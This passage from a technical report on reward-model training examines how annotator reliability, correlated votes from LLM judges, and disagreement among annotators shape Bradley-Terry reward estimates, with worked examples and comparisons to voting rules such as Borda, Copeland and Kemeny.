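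*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), however, found that with the total fixed at 2,500 ratings, the best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the metric. As many as 100 raters per item could make a test more sensitive to real differences. That result concerns evaluation, where some metrics need an accurate value for each item, whereas in training a reward model can average out the noise across similar pairs.

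A researcher could test this directly on MultiPref by training one reward model on all four votes for about 2,600 pairs and another on one vote for each of the 10,461 pairs, then comparing their accuracy and calibration on the same held-out votes. *ResponseRank* already uses the two procedures this test needs, drawing one vote per pair and training on random subsets of the data. But it drops ties, which make up about 26% of the individual votes in its length-filtered version of the dataset. The test would have to keep or replace them so that both models train on the same number of votes.

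## Weighting votes by reliability and independence

The BT loss gives every vote the same influence, which is right only if the voters are equally reliable and make their errors independently. This section assumes that everyone judges by the same standard, so one shared reward is the right target; the next section drops this assumption. A careless annotator's vote should then count for less than a careful one's, and ten samples from one language model should count for less than the votes of ten people.

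### Two models of an unreliable annotator

In 2013 Chen and colleagues extended the BT model to crowdworkers of varying quality, in a method called Crowd-BT. It assumes that annotator u reports the BT verdict with probability η_u and the opposite verdict otherwise:

P(u votes for A) = η_u σ(Δ) + (1 − η_u) σ(−Δ).

With η_u = 1, this is the ordinary BT model. With η_u = 0.5, the vote gives no information about which response is better, and below 0.5 the annotator tends to pick the worse one. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to η_u = 0.95 for every annotator.

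Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, put the differences between annotators somewhere else. In the BT model a voter perceives each response's score plus random noise. Jin and colleagues divide that noise by a number γ_u, so accurate annotators perceive the scores with less of it. The probability of a vote for A becomes

σ(γ_u Δ).

The two models can agree on moderately difficult pairs and still differ on easy ones:

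| True gap Δ | Mixture, η = 0.8 | Scale, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

Under the mixture, the annotator gets a fifth of the pairs wrong no matter how obvious the answer is, as someone who doesn't always read the responses might. Under the scale model, the annotator struggles with close pairs but rarely misses an obvious one, which seems more like a lack of expertise. Jin and colleagues prefer the scale model because it keeps the original account of noisy perception and extends to rankings of three or more items.

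Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) object in *From Social to Individuals* that mixture models treat unreliable voters as partly adversarial, when some of them merely click at random. With two possible votes, this makes no difference to the loss, since guessing on 40% of pairs gives the same probabilities as reversing 20% of verdicts. They also describe annotators who favour one side of the screen, which neither η_u nor γ_u can represent. They give each annotator a position bias, which in BT terms means adding a constant b_u to the gap when A is on the favoured side and subtracting it when B is.

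### Fitting rewards and reliabilities together

Nobody knows the annotators' reliabilities in advance, and estimating them requires rewards to compare their votes with. The usual answer is to alternate. For the scale model:

1. Set every γ_u to 1, which gives the ordinary BT loss, and train the reward model.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and fit each γ_u to that annotator's votes. This is a logistic regression with a single coefficient. If an annotator sides with the reward model on 80 of 100 pairs that all have a gap of 1, γ_u is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the count is 60, γ_u is 0.41.
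3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and train the rewards again, with a loss of ℓ(γ_uΔ) for a vote for A and ℓ(−γ_uΔ) for a vote for B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither set of numbers changes much.

Jin and colleagues take one gradient step at a time instead of solving each half completely. They prove that the loss is convex in the scores and in the reliabilities separately, but it isn't convex in both together, so the result can depend on the starting point. Their convergence guarantee requires starting reasonably close to the true values. They also average the loss within each annotator before averaging over annotators, so someone with ten votes has as much total influence as someone with a thousand. As with vote counts per pair, this averaging departs from maximum likelihood whenever the counts differ.

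For the mixture, step 2 can set the new η_u to the average probability that the annotator's votes were genuine rather than flipped. For example, if an annotator with η = 0.8 votes for A when the current gap is −2, the probability that the vote is genuine is 0.8 × 0.119/(0.8 × 0.119 + 0.2 × 0.881), or about 35%.

Some quantities have to be fixed by convention. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so Jin and colleagues make the scores sum to zero. In the scale model, doubling every gap and halving every γ_u also leaves the probabilities the same. A developer can fix the scale by setting the average of log γ_u to zero, or by setting γ = 1 for one trusted annotator. The choice doesn't affect the ranking, but it determines whose votes σ(Δ) predicts. The probabilities also stay the same if every gap changes sign and every annotator becomes adversarial. Only an assumption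 that annotators are mostly better than chance rules this out.

A scale convention can't make up for a lack of overlap between annotators. If one annotator alone judges all the poems, a flexible network can double the reward gaps on poems while that annotator's γ_u halves. If every pair has a single vote, a network that can memorise its training data will match each vote, making every annotator look reliable. Reliability can be estimated only where annotators judge the same pairs, or pairs so similar that the network has to treat them alike. Even then, an annotator whose few votes all happen to agree with the reward model gets an infinite γ_u unless a penalty limits it.

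### What the vote fraction leaves out

Suppose an annotator with γ = 2 votes for A and one with γ = 0.5 votes for B. The vote fraction is one half, so the soft-label loss puts the gap at zero. The likelihood gives the loss ℓ(2Δ) + ℓ(−Δ/2), whose slope is

−2σ(−2Δ) + ½σ(Δ/2).

This is zero at Δ ≈ 0.86. If the two annotators swap votes, the minimum moves to −0.86. The vote fraction is the same in both cases but the better response is different, so the fraction is no longer a sufficient summary of the votes. The earlier equality between separate votes and vote fractions relied on every vote having the same gap inside the loss, but here the gap differs between annotators.

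Writing out the loss shows what a developer would need to store instead. Let y_u be 1 if annotator u voted for A and 0 otherwise. The total is

Σ log(1 + e^(γ_uΔ)) − Δ·Σ γ_u y_u.

If the reliabilities are known, the record needs only the weighted count Σ γ_u y_u and a list of who voted. If training is still estimating them, the record needs every vote with its annotator identifier.

Weighting each vote by γ_u in the ordinary BT loss does not give the same result. In the example, it gives a weighted vote fraction of 2/2.5 = 0.8 and a gap of 1.39, which is too large. The weighted BT loss treats both annotators as equally likely to pick the better response, whereas in the scale model the second annotator chooses wrongly fairly often even when the gap is wide. The two losses have the same slope at Δ = 0, but their slopes diverge as the gap grows.

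Under the mixture, one reliable annotator can offset a clear majority. If four annotators with η = 0.6 vote for A and one with η = 0.9 votes for B, the best gap is zero. Near a gap of zero, each vote's pull is proportional to 2η − 1, so the four votes for A have a combined pull of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, equal to that of the single vote for B. If only one of the weaker annotators had voted for A, and the vote for B were unchanged, the loss would have no finite minimiser, because the likelihood would keep rising as the gap widened in B's favour.

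### Estimating reliability with repeated and known-answer questions

With alternating estimation, a developer estimates annotators' reliability from their agreement with a reward model trained on their own votes. The developer can also spend some of the budget on measuring reliability directly.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Its model is the mixture in another form: an annotator attends to a share *a* of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The usual check is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs, but a careful annotator may disagree with an expert on a close call. The paper uses estimated preference probabilities from four datasets to calculate a lower bound on the error of any test to tell a fully attentive annotator from a less attentive one. On three of the datasets, including HelpSteer, reducing the error to a reasonable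 level took between 100 and 500 checked pairs. For someone who labels about a thousand pairs a week, an expert would have to redo roughly a tenth to a half of a week's work.

Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If an attentive annotator still ends up guessing with probability δ the second time, the two answers agree with probability

1/2 + a(1 − δ)/2.

With a = 0.9 and δ = 0, the expected agreement is 95%, and by the binomial variance about 76 repeated pairs are enough to estimate a with a standard error of 0.05. With δ = 0.2, about 300 pairs are needed. Both estimates require knowing δ, because the agreement rate determines only the product a(1 − δ).

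Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small because a committed annotator should be consistent over time. But when participants in the small memory study described earlier chose between language model responses, they repeated their choice only 68% of the time, which makes a(1 − δ) equal to 0.36. It seems more likely that they found many of the pairs close than that they paid attention to only about a third of them. If a person chooses afresh each time and picks their favourite with probability p, then 1 − δ equals (2p − 1)², so repeated questions also become uninformative when the pairs are hard. However, repeated questions don't penalise someone for having stable preferences that differ from the expert's.

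Known-answer questions, often called golden questions, avoid close pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, choose them with an existing reward model, taking the pairs on which its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, among the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They tested the questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Annotators who answered all the golden questions correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary pairs than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when annotators were instead separated by a common survey check, an inserted instruction such as "please select the first option". Such instructions are easy to spot, so a careless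 annotator can pass the check without reading anything else.

Golden questions measure η well but γ poorly. An annotator with γ = 0.5 is of little use on close pairs, but on questions with a gap of 6 will get each one right with probability σ(3), about 95%, and ten out of ten right 62% of the time. A question gives the most Fisher information about γ when γΔ is about 2.4, where the annotator is right 92% of the time. A developer who uses the scale model should therefore include some questions of medium difficulty, although their "known" answers are less certain. Letting a reward model choose the questions is also somewhat circular, because annotators who share its mistakes will pass. Neither study of annotator quality tested whether its estimates improve a reward model's training.

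### How many independent votes a record is worth

This method assumes that annotators make their errors independently. Suppose a dataset has three verdicts per pair from copies of one LLM judge and two from people. The copies agree even when they are wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence that a verdict is correct. They still dominate the first reward model because they outnumber the people, and step 2 then rates them as highly reliable and the people as poor annotators.

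Let ρ be the correlation between two votes on the same pair, measured across pairs that have the same true gap. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance

(v/n)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

because each vote is correlated with the n − 1 others. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

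Ten votes with ρ = 0.3 are worth 10/3.7 ≈ 2.7 independent ones. More votes barely help, since n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation ρ | 5 votes | 10 votes | 100 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The simplest way to use n_eff is to multiply each pair's cross-entropy by it. The two objectives compared earlier are the extreme cases, since weighting by n is right when ρ = 0 and giving every pair the same weight is right when ρ = 1. If the errors in the 1–0 and 5–4 records are unrelated, ρ = 0.3 gives them weights of 1 and 2.6 and a shared gap of 0.74, compared with 0.41 when weighting by n and 1.25 with equal weights. If every pair has the same number of votes, n_eff is a common factor and doesn't change where the loss is smallest. Correlation alone doesn't bias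 the vote fraction, whose average over many pairs is still right, but ignoring correlation gives heavily sampled pairs too much influence and treats a lopsided record as strong evidence.

The beta-binomial likelihood is a fuller treatment, in which each pair has its own probability of attracting a vote for A. This probability is drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ = σ(Δ), and the spread around the mean represents misperceptions of the pair that all the voters share. Given this probability, the votes are independent. If the distribution has concentration s = 1/ρ − 1, two votes on the same pair have correlation ρ.

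The likelihood is easiest to follow one vote at a time. After k of the first n votes have gone to A, the next goes to A with probability

(μs + k)/(s + n).

For two equally good responses (a gap of zero) and ρ = 0.3, the first vote goes to A with probability 50%. If it does, the second also goes to A with probability 65%, and after nine votes for A, the tenth does with probability 90%. The loss on the record is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a 10–0 record it is 2.6, compared with 6.9 if the votes are independent, because the later votes are largely predictable from the first few.

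This changes the minimiser as well as the weight. For the 4–1 pair, the gap that minimises the loss is 1.39 when the votes are independent but 0.89 when ρ = 0.3, because later votes for A add less than the first one did, while the only vote for B counts in full. A unanimous record still has no finite minimiser.

Estimating ρ is harder than using it, because a 10–0 record from one judge could mean either that A is clearly better or that the judge has a consistent misconception. To distinguish the two, the developer needs other evidence, such as human votes on a sample of pairs. ρ can also be fitted together with the reward model, because the network has to give similar pairs similar reward gaps, but the estimate will then include anything about the pairs that the network fails to capture.

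### Repeated verdicts from one LLM judge

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate each of a judge's answers into the value that best fits all the answers together, a persistent discrepancy, and noise that varies from call to call. Repeated calls average out the noise but not the discrepancy. If the discrepancy has variance τ² and the noise has variance ν², two calls have correlation τ²/(τ² + ν²), which can be used to compute the effective number of votes. They asked six language models to estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and found large persistent inconsistencies between answers to differently worded questions. The models estimated dollar amounts, so the result applies to judgements of responses only by analogy.

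Judging each pair in both orders helps correct for position bias. In their 2023 work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's preference probabilities over the two orders. This average doesn't favour either position, but it understates the gap between the responses. Suppose the true gap is 1 in log-odds, in favour of A, and the judge adds 2 to whichever response comes first. It prefers A with probability σ(3) = 95% when A is first and σ(−1) = 27% when A is second. The average, 61%, corresponds to a gap of only 0.45, whereas averaging the log-odds, 3 and −1, gives exactly 1. If a judge's position bias is constant, averaging the log-odds or fitting the bias as a parameter is therefore better than using the average probability as a soft label.

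How often the order of two responses changes a judge's verdict depends on how close the responses are. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 language models judge answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the models compared every pair in both orders. A judge was counted as inconsistent on a pair if its verdict on which answer was better changed with the order. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, as happens when a developer samples several responses from the model in training.

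| Judge | Inconsistent, easy set | Inconsistent, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (most consistent) | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (least consistent on the hard set) | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures aren't quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people. Even so, only three of the 13 models were more consistent than the human annotators on the hard set, one of them barely. Some inconsistency is appropriate when two answers are about equally good. A judge without position bias that picks its favourite 85% of the time would be inconsistent on 25% of pairs. But overall scores barely changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This suggests the inconsistency comes more from position bias than from chance.

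Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16%. This probably also makes the verdicts more dependent on each other, since a poor criterion now affects all fifteen pairs for that question. Fewer contradictions improve the training data only if the criteria are good.

Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between inconsistency and error on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known better answers. Within a single judge, the relationship is much weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness. Agreement was least useful for the most self-consistent frontier model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 77% of cases at least 80% of that model's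 samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Consistency can therefore help a developer choose a judge, but a 10–0 record from that judge is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### Panels of different models

Asking several models, rather than sampling one model repeatedly, reduces the correlation between errors. On mathematics and science questions, Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found a correlation of 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. The last figure is still high because models trained separately tend to find the same problems difficult.

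The same paper uses the beta-binomial model to predict how often a panel is right. Applying that model to four votes on a preference pair, each right 80% of the time, gives:

| Source of the four votes | ρ | Effective votes | Unanimous records | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 0 | 4 | 41% | 0.4% |
| Different families | 0.47 | 1.7 | 69% | 9% |
| Same family | 0.52 | 1.6 | 72% | 10% |
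| One model, resampled | 0.68 | 1.3 | 81% | 14% |

Correlated voters are unanimous more often than independent voters, and their unanimity is weaker evidence. A mixed panel is better than resampling one judge, but it is much closer to resampling than to four independent voters.

The paper's own results look more favourable to panels, but much of that advantage comes from the form of the task. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while a vote over one answer from each of four models was right 70% of the time. Models that get a competition problem wrong usually give different wrong answers, so the correct answer needs only a few votes to win. A preference vote has two possible values, so any two wrong votes agree. In the paper's data, all four models agreed on the same wrong answer 0% of the time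 on AIME and 14% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which, as the paper notes, wrong answers are forced to coincide.

This affects how to interpret the paper's training experiment, which used agreement across models in place of the correct answers. Several solutions to each problem were sampled, and the model was fine-tuned on those that the agreement signal marked as correct. With models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, this recovered most of the improvement gained from using the correct answers. The experiment involved no reward model or preference pairs.

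Even in voting, the panel's advantage disappeared in some comparisons. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the panel's members were about equally strong, the difference between a mixed panel and the same number of samples from one model ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes this to the models' errors no longer differing. On AIME 2024, it also found that agreement among one model's samples separated correct majorities from wrong ones better than agreement within the panel did, even though the panel was right more often. A vote fraction used as a soft label has to both favour the correct answer and indicate how likely the majority is to be right, so the mixed panel isn't automatically the better source.

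Feng and colleagues tested panels on preference pairs and found smaller gains. A panel of three strong judges was inconsistent on 24.5% of hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. For a panel of three weaker judges, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. On easy pairs, the panels reduced inconsistency by 7% and 13%, respectively. They measured consistency but didn't train a reward model on the verdicts.

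Among these studies of LLM judges, only Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a reward model on repeated verdicts. It is a generative reward model, meaning a language model that writes a critique and then names the better response, so it differs from the networks with a single score that this report mostly discusses. In each round the model judges every pair eight times, and reinforcement learning rewards the verdicts that match a label made from its own votes. The simplest version uses the current majority. Their version adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and gives a small bonus to verdicts whose critiques resemble the others. These are the average scores on five benchmarks:

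| Training signal | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Majority of current votes | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current votes and earlier labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current votes, earlier labels and critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Human-annotated labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The full method did better than human labels, but the human-label run had no critique bonus. Without the bonus, the model's own labels did half a point better than human labels on the smaller model and 0.3 points worse on the larger one. Self-agreement was clearly useful here, even though the votes must have been highly correlated. Liang and colleagues reduced the votes to a single label each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether vote fractions, or weights that allow for correlation, would have worked better. It also didn't include votes from other models.

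Until someone runs that comparison, the variance formula gives a rough guide to allocating LLM calls. With the correlations above, four samples from one model are worth 1.3 independent votes, and 32 samples are worth 1.4. One vote from each of four families is worth 1.7, and eight from each (32 calls in total) are worth 1.9. The correlations come from solving problems, so the values for judging will differ, but the order should hold as long as samples from the same model share more errors than samples from different models.

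The correction matters most when a dataset mixes LLM verdicts with human ones. Suppose ten samples from one LLM judge favour A and three human annotators favour B. Pooling these as thirteen votes gives a gap of 1.20 in favour of A. If the ten samples count as 1.4 votes and the three annotators vote independently, the gap is 0.76 in favour of B.

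## What a single reward means when annotators disagree

Weighting votes by reliability assumes that careful annotators would all give the same answer. If some people want a short reply and others a thorough one, they will disagree however careful they are. When the reward model gives each response only one score, the loss function then also determines how much each group's preference counts.

### Pooled votes average probabilities, not rewards

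Suppose every annotator follows the BT model but has their own reward gap, A minus B. A third of them have a gap of 4 and two thirds have a gap of −1.2. The mean gap is (4 − 1.2 − 1.2)/3 ≈ 0.53, in favour of A. The first group votes for A 98% of the time and the second group 23%, so A's share of the pooled votes is 0.482. The BT loss fits a gap of ln(0.482/0.518) ≈ −0.07, in favour of B.

The sign changes because σ flattens out at large gaps. The first group already votes for A almost every time, so increasing its gap from 4 to 40 would raise the pooled fraction only to 0.488. This third of the annotators can't put A ahead, however strongly they prefer it.

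Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but harms the minority greatly. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity and, in datasets that combine two sets of instructions, which set the annotator followed.

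Collecting more anonymous votes from different people can't solve the problem. If everyone had a gap of −0.07, votes for A would arrive at exactly the same rate as in the divided population, yet the average reward favours A in one population and B in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons alone can't identify the order of average rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous model of how rewards produce votes.

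### Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count

When a pair's scores are not constrained by other pairs, the fitted gap ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) always favours the majority's choice. With three or more responses to one prompt, the scores have to fit several pairs at once, and a response can win a majority in every comparison without getting the highest score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores instead rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. This is equivalent to the voting rule of that name, which awards points for places in each voter's ranking. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. If one response scores higher than another, it has a higher predicted probability of beating each third response and a better than even predicted chance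 of beating the other. Its predicted vote total is therefore higher, and so is its actual total, because the two totals must match under the condition given earlier.

Here are ten annotators who each rank three responses consistently:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 6–4, and B beats C by 9–1. On average, A gets 60% of the votes in its comparisons and B gets 65%. Fitting the BT model to the three vote fractions gives scores of 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest score, although six of the ten annotators rank A first.

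The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of the five annotators in the first row claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 55% and A would come first.

How closely the Borda order matches the order of average rewards depends on how people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two orders agree if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. Otherwise they can differ, even when every pairwise majority favours the response with the higher average. When people always vote for the response they value more, the Borda count replaces each person's reward with its percentile among that person's rewards for all the responses. Extreme likes and dislikes then count for less. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers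 note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of the votes against each of the others. The BT loss therefore ranks it first, with a reward only 0.013 higher.

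### Repetition counts become weights

If the BT model is correct, asking about one pair more often makes the estimate of its score gap more precise without changing the value being estimated. When no set of scores fits all the votes, asking more often also changes that value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Annotators notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds of their votes are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for a small ε. Every majority is correct, but a fit with equal counts ranks B above A, with scores of 10ε/3 for B, 8ε/3 for A and 0 for C.

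Xing attributes these log-odds to limited attention, but disagreement can produce the same pattern. The ten annotators above have log-odds of 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20, close to the ratio of 1 to 1 to 5.

Now suppose annotators compare A with B w times as often as they compare the other two pairs. For small gaps σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so the BT fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. Let a and b be the scores of A and B relative to C, and let d = a − b. The fit minimises

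w(d − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

w(d − ε) + (a − ε) = 0,

−w(d − ε) + (b − 5ε) = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (2w + 1)d = (2w − 4)ε, or

d = (w − 2)ε/(w + 0.5).

| A–B comparisons per comparison of each other pair (w) | Fitted gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67ε |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.44ε |
| 10 | +0.76ε |

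Collecting four times as many votes on A and B reverses their ranking, even though the vote fractions stay the same. The direct comparison estimates the gap between A and B as ε, while the route through C estimates it as ε − 5ε = −4ε. The fit averages these estimates with weights w and 1/2, respectively, because the indirect route chains two comparisons. If the BT model were correct, both routes would estimate the same gap, and w would affect only the noise. The reversal doesn't depend on ε being small. For the ten annotators, the exact solution of the BT equations gives a gap of −0.15 when w = 1 and +0.23 when w = 4.

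Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, in general, Bradley-Terry training minimises a KL divergence averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears. A developer who sends contested pairs back for extra votes therefore changes what the model learns, and the change persists even with unlimited data.

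This complicates the earlier advice to weight each pair by its vote count. If the BT model fits badly and the extra votes were meant only to improve precision, equal weights keep the target from depending on which pairs received those votes. However, they also let pairs with few votes add more noise.

The choice of responses to compare can also change the ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of annotator judge three responses, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second. The researchers also estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as the responses. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of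 the questions and the top option for 136. These figures rely on a model of how rewards produce survey answers, because the respondents didn't compare options in pairs.

Developers can check whether any set of scores would fit their data. Xing shows that exact BT scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the three-response example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Xing tested this condition on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the BT model was true (p = 0.008). So no single score per model fits these votes exactly. But the best scores lose only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and part of that is sampling noise.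 Counting ties as half-votes weakened the evidence to p = 0.06. The misfit may be larger for individual responses, because each model's record averages over many prompts.

### The social-choice case for majority labels

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, judge voting rules by the properties the rules guarantee. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote, and a rule is *Condorcet consistent* if it ranks such a response first whenever there is one. A rule is *pairwise-majority consistent* if it returns the order given by the pairwise majorities whenever they fit together into one order. A rule is *majority consistent* if it ranks first any response that more than half the voters rank first. For the ten annotators, all three properties require A to rank first, so the BT loss on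 vote fractions violates all three.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a small change secures them. Their loss is the BT loss on majority labels. The Borda argument shows why this works. With labels of 0 and 1, a response's total is the number of majorities it wins, so the scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by that number. A wins two majorities, B one and C none. (Because A never loses, its score has no finite optimum, but the order is the same under a small penalty on the scores.)

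The guarantee requires a label for every pair of responses and a model that can give each response any score. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ge and colleagues of rewards that are linear in their parameters. In that setting even Pareto optimality can fail, so the model may not rank A above B even when every voter does. Majority labels restored pairwise-majority consistency but not the other properties, and Ge and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version of the Copeland rule to recover Pareto optimality and majority consistency. A large neural network is more flexible than a linear model, but it can't set every score independently either.

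Xiao and colleagues also prove that ordinary training is Condorcet and pairwise-majority consistent when each pair has exactly one label, and offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works so well. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person's vote. If a different annotator, picked at random from the ten, judges each pair, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B also wins both its comparisons 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so the theorem guarantees the top place to B as often as to A. If the majority of five random votes decides each pair, A wins both its comparisons 47% of the time and B 31%. The theorem guarantees consistency only with the recorded labels, and each pair needs many votes before those labels reliably match the population's majorities.

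### What vote fractions preserve

The best argument for B is that it beats C 9–1 while A beats B only 6–4, but majority labels treat the two wins as equally decisive. Nine of the ten annotators rank B first or second, while four rank A last. If every annotator's rewards for first, second and third place are 2, 1 and 0, the averages are 1.3 for B and 1.2 for A. If the six annotators who prefer A feel much more strongly than the others, A has the higher average. The votes don't show which is true, but the vote fractions at least record how widely annotators support each response.

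Xiao and colleagues also argue for keeping the fractions. If three people prefer one response and two prefer the other, a language model that always produces the winner ignores two of the five. Under their proposal, *preference matching*, the model would produce the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. The BT loss on vote fractions achieves this if the BT model can represent the votes and the language model generates responses in proportion to e^r, where r is the reward. Majority labels treat the 3–2 split as if all five people preferred the same response. Developers who want one best answer therefore have reason to choose a different loss from those who want output that reflects the range of opinion.

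In many datasets the two losses conflict less than this suggests. If a prompt has only two responses, both losses give the higher reward to the one most annotators preferred, as long as the model can set the gap between the two rewards freely. MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt. The conflict matters more when annotators rank many responses to each prompt, as in OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, which used four to nine.

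### Losses built to follow other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses that imitate two voting rules and can be trained by gradient descent. One imitates the Copeland rule. The other imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Let y be 1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. The soft Copeland loss is

−y·s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², with s(Δ) = tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)],

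where β and τ control how abruptly s switches from negative to positive and λ keeps the gaps finite. The soft Kemeny loss is σ(−yΔ/τ), a smooth count of the votes that the scores contradict.

Less has been proved about the soft Copeland loss than its name implies. An and colleagues show that the loss finds which response in a single pair the majority prefers, which the BT loss also does. A second theorem shows that the average of s approaches a Copeland count, but the wins counted are those implied by the model's own scores, not by the votes. Neither theorem shows which ranking the loss produces for several responses.

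We can work out that ranking when s is very steep. Averaged over a pair's votes, the first term of the loss is −(2p̂ − 1)s(Δ), so a lopsided vote still counts for more than a close one. As s approaches a step from −1 to 1 and λ goes to zero, minimising the loss summed over equally sampled pairs gives the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which is the Kemeny rule. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 90% and C beats A with 55%. Each response wins one majority, so all three tie under the Copeland rule, but this loss ranks them A, B, C. The BT loss on majority labels is a simpler way to get the Copeland order.

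Both new losses are harder to optimise than the BT loss because they flatten out on badly ranked pairs. If the model scores B higher by 5, the loss for one vote for A has a slope of 0.99 under BT but only 0.007 under soft Kemeny with τ = 1. An and colleagues tested their losses in synthetic experiments, so how they behave on real annotators' votes is unknown.

### Estimating the average reward

None of these voting rules recovers the average reward. In the first example, both the majority label and the vote fraction favour B. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the natural target for a single model. They prove, under weak conditions, that only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) gives the same order of responses for every set of rewards consistent with people's preferences. They also argue that unequal weights would need a special justification. The average can't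 be determined from anonymous votes, so Shirali and colleagues examine what additional information would be enough.

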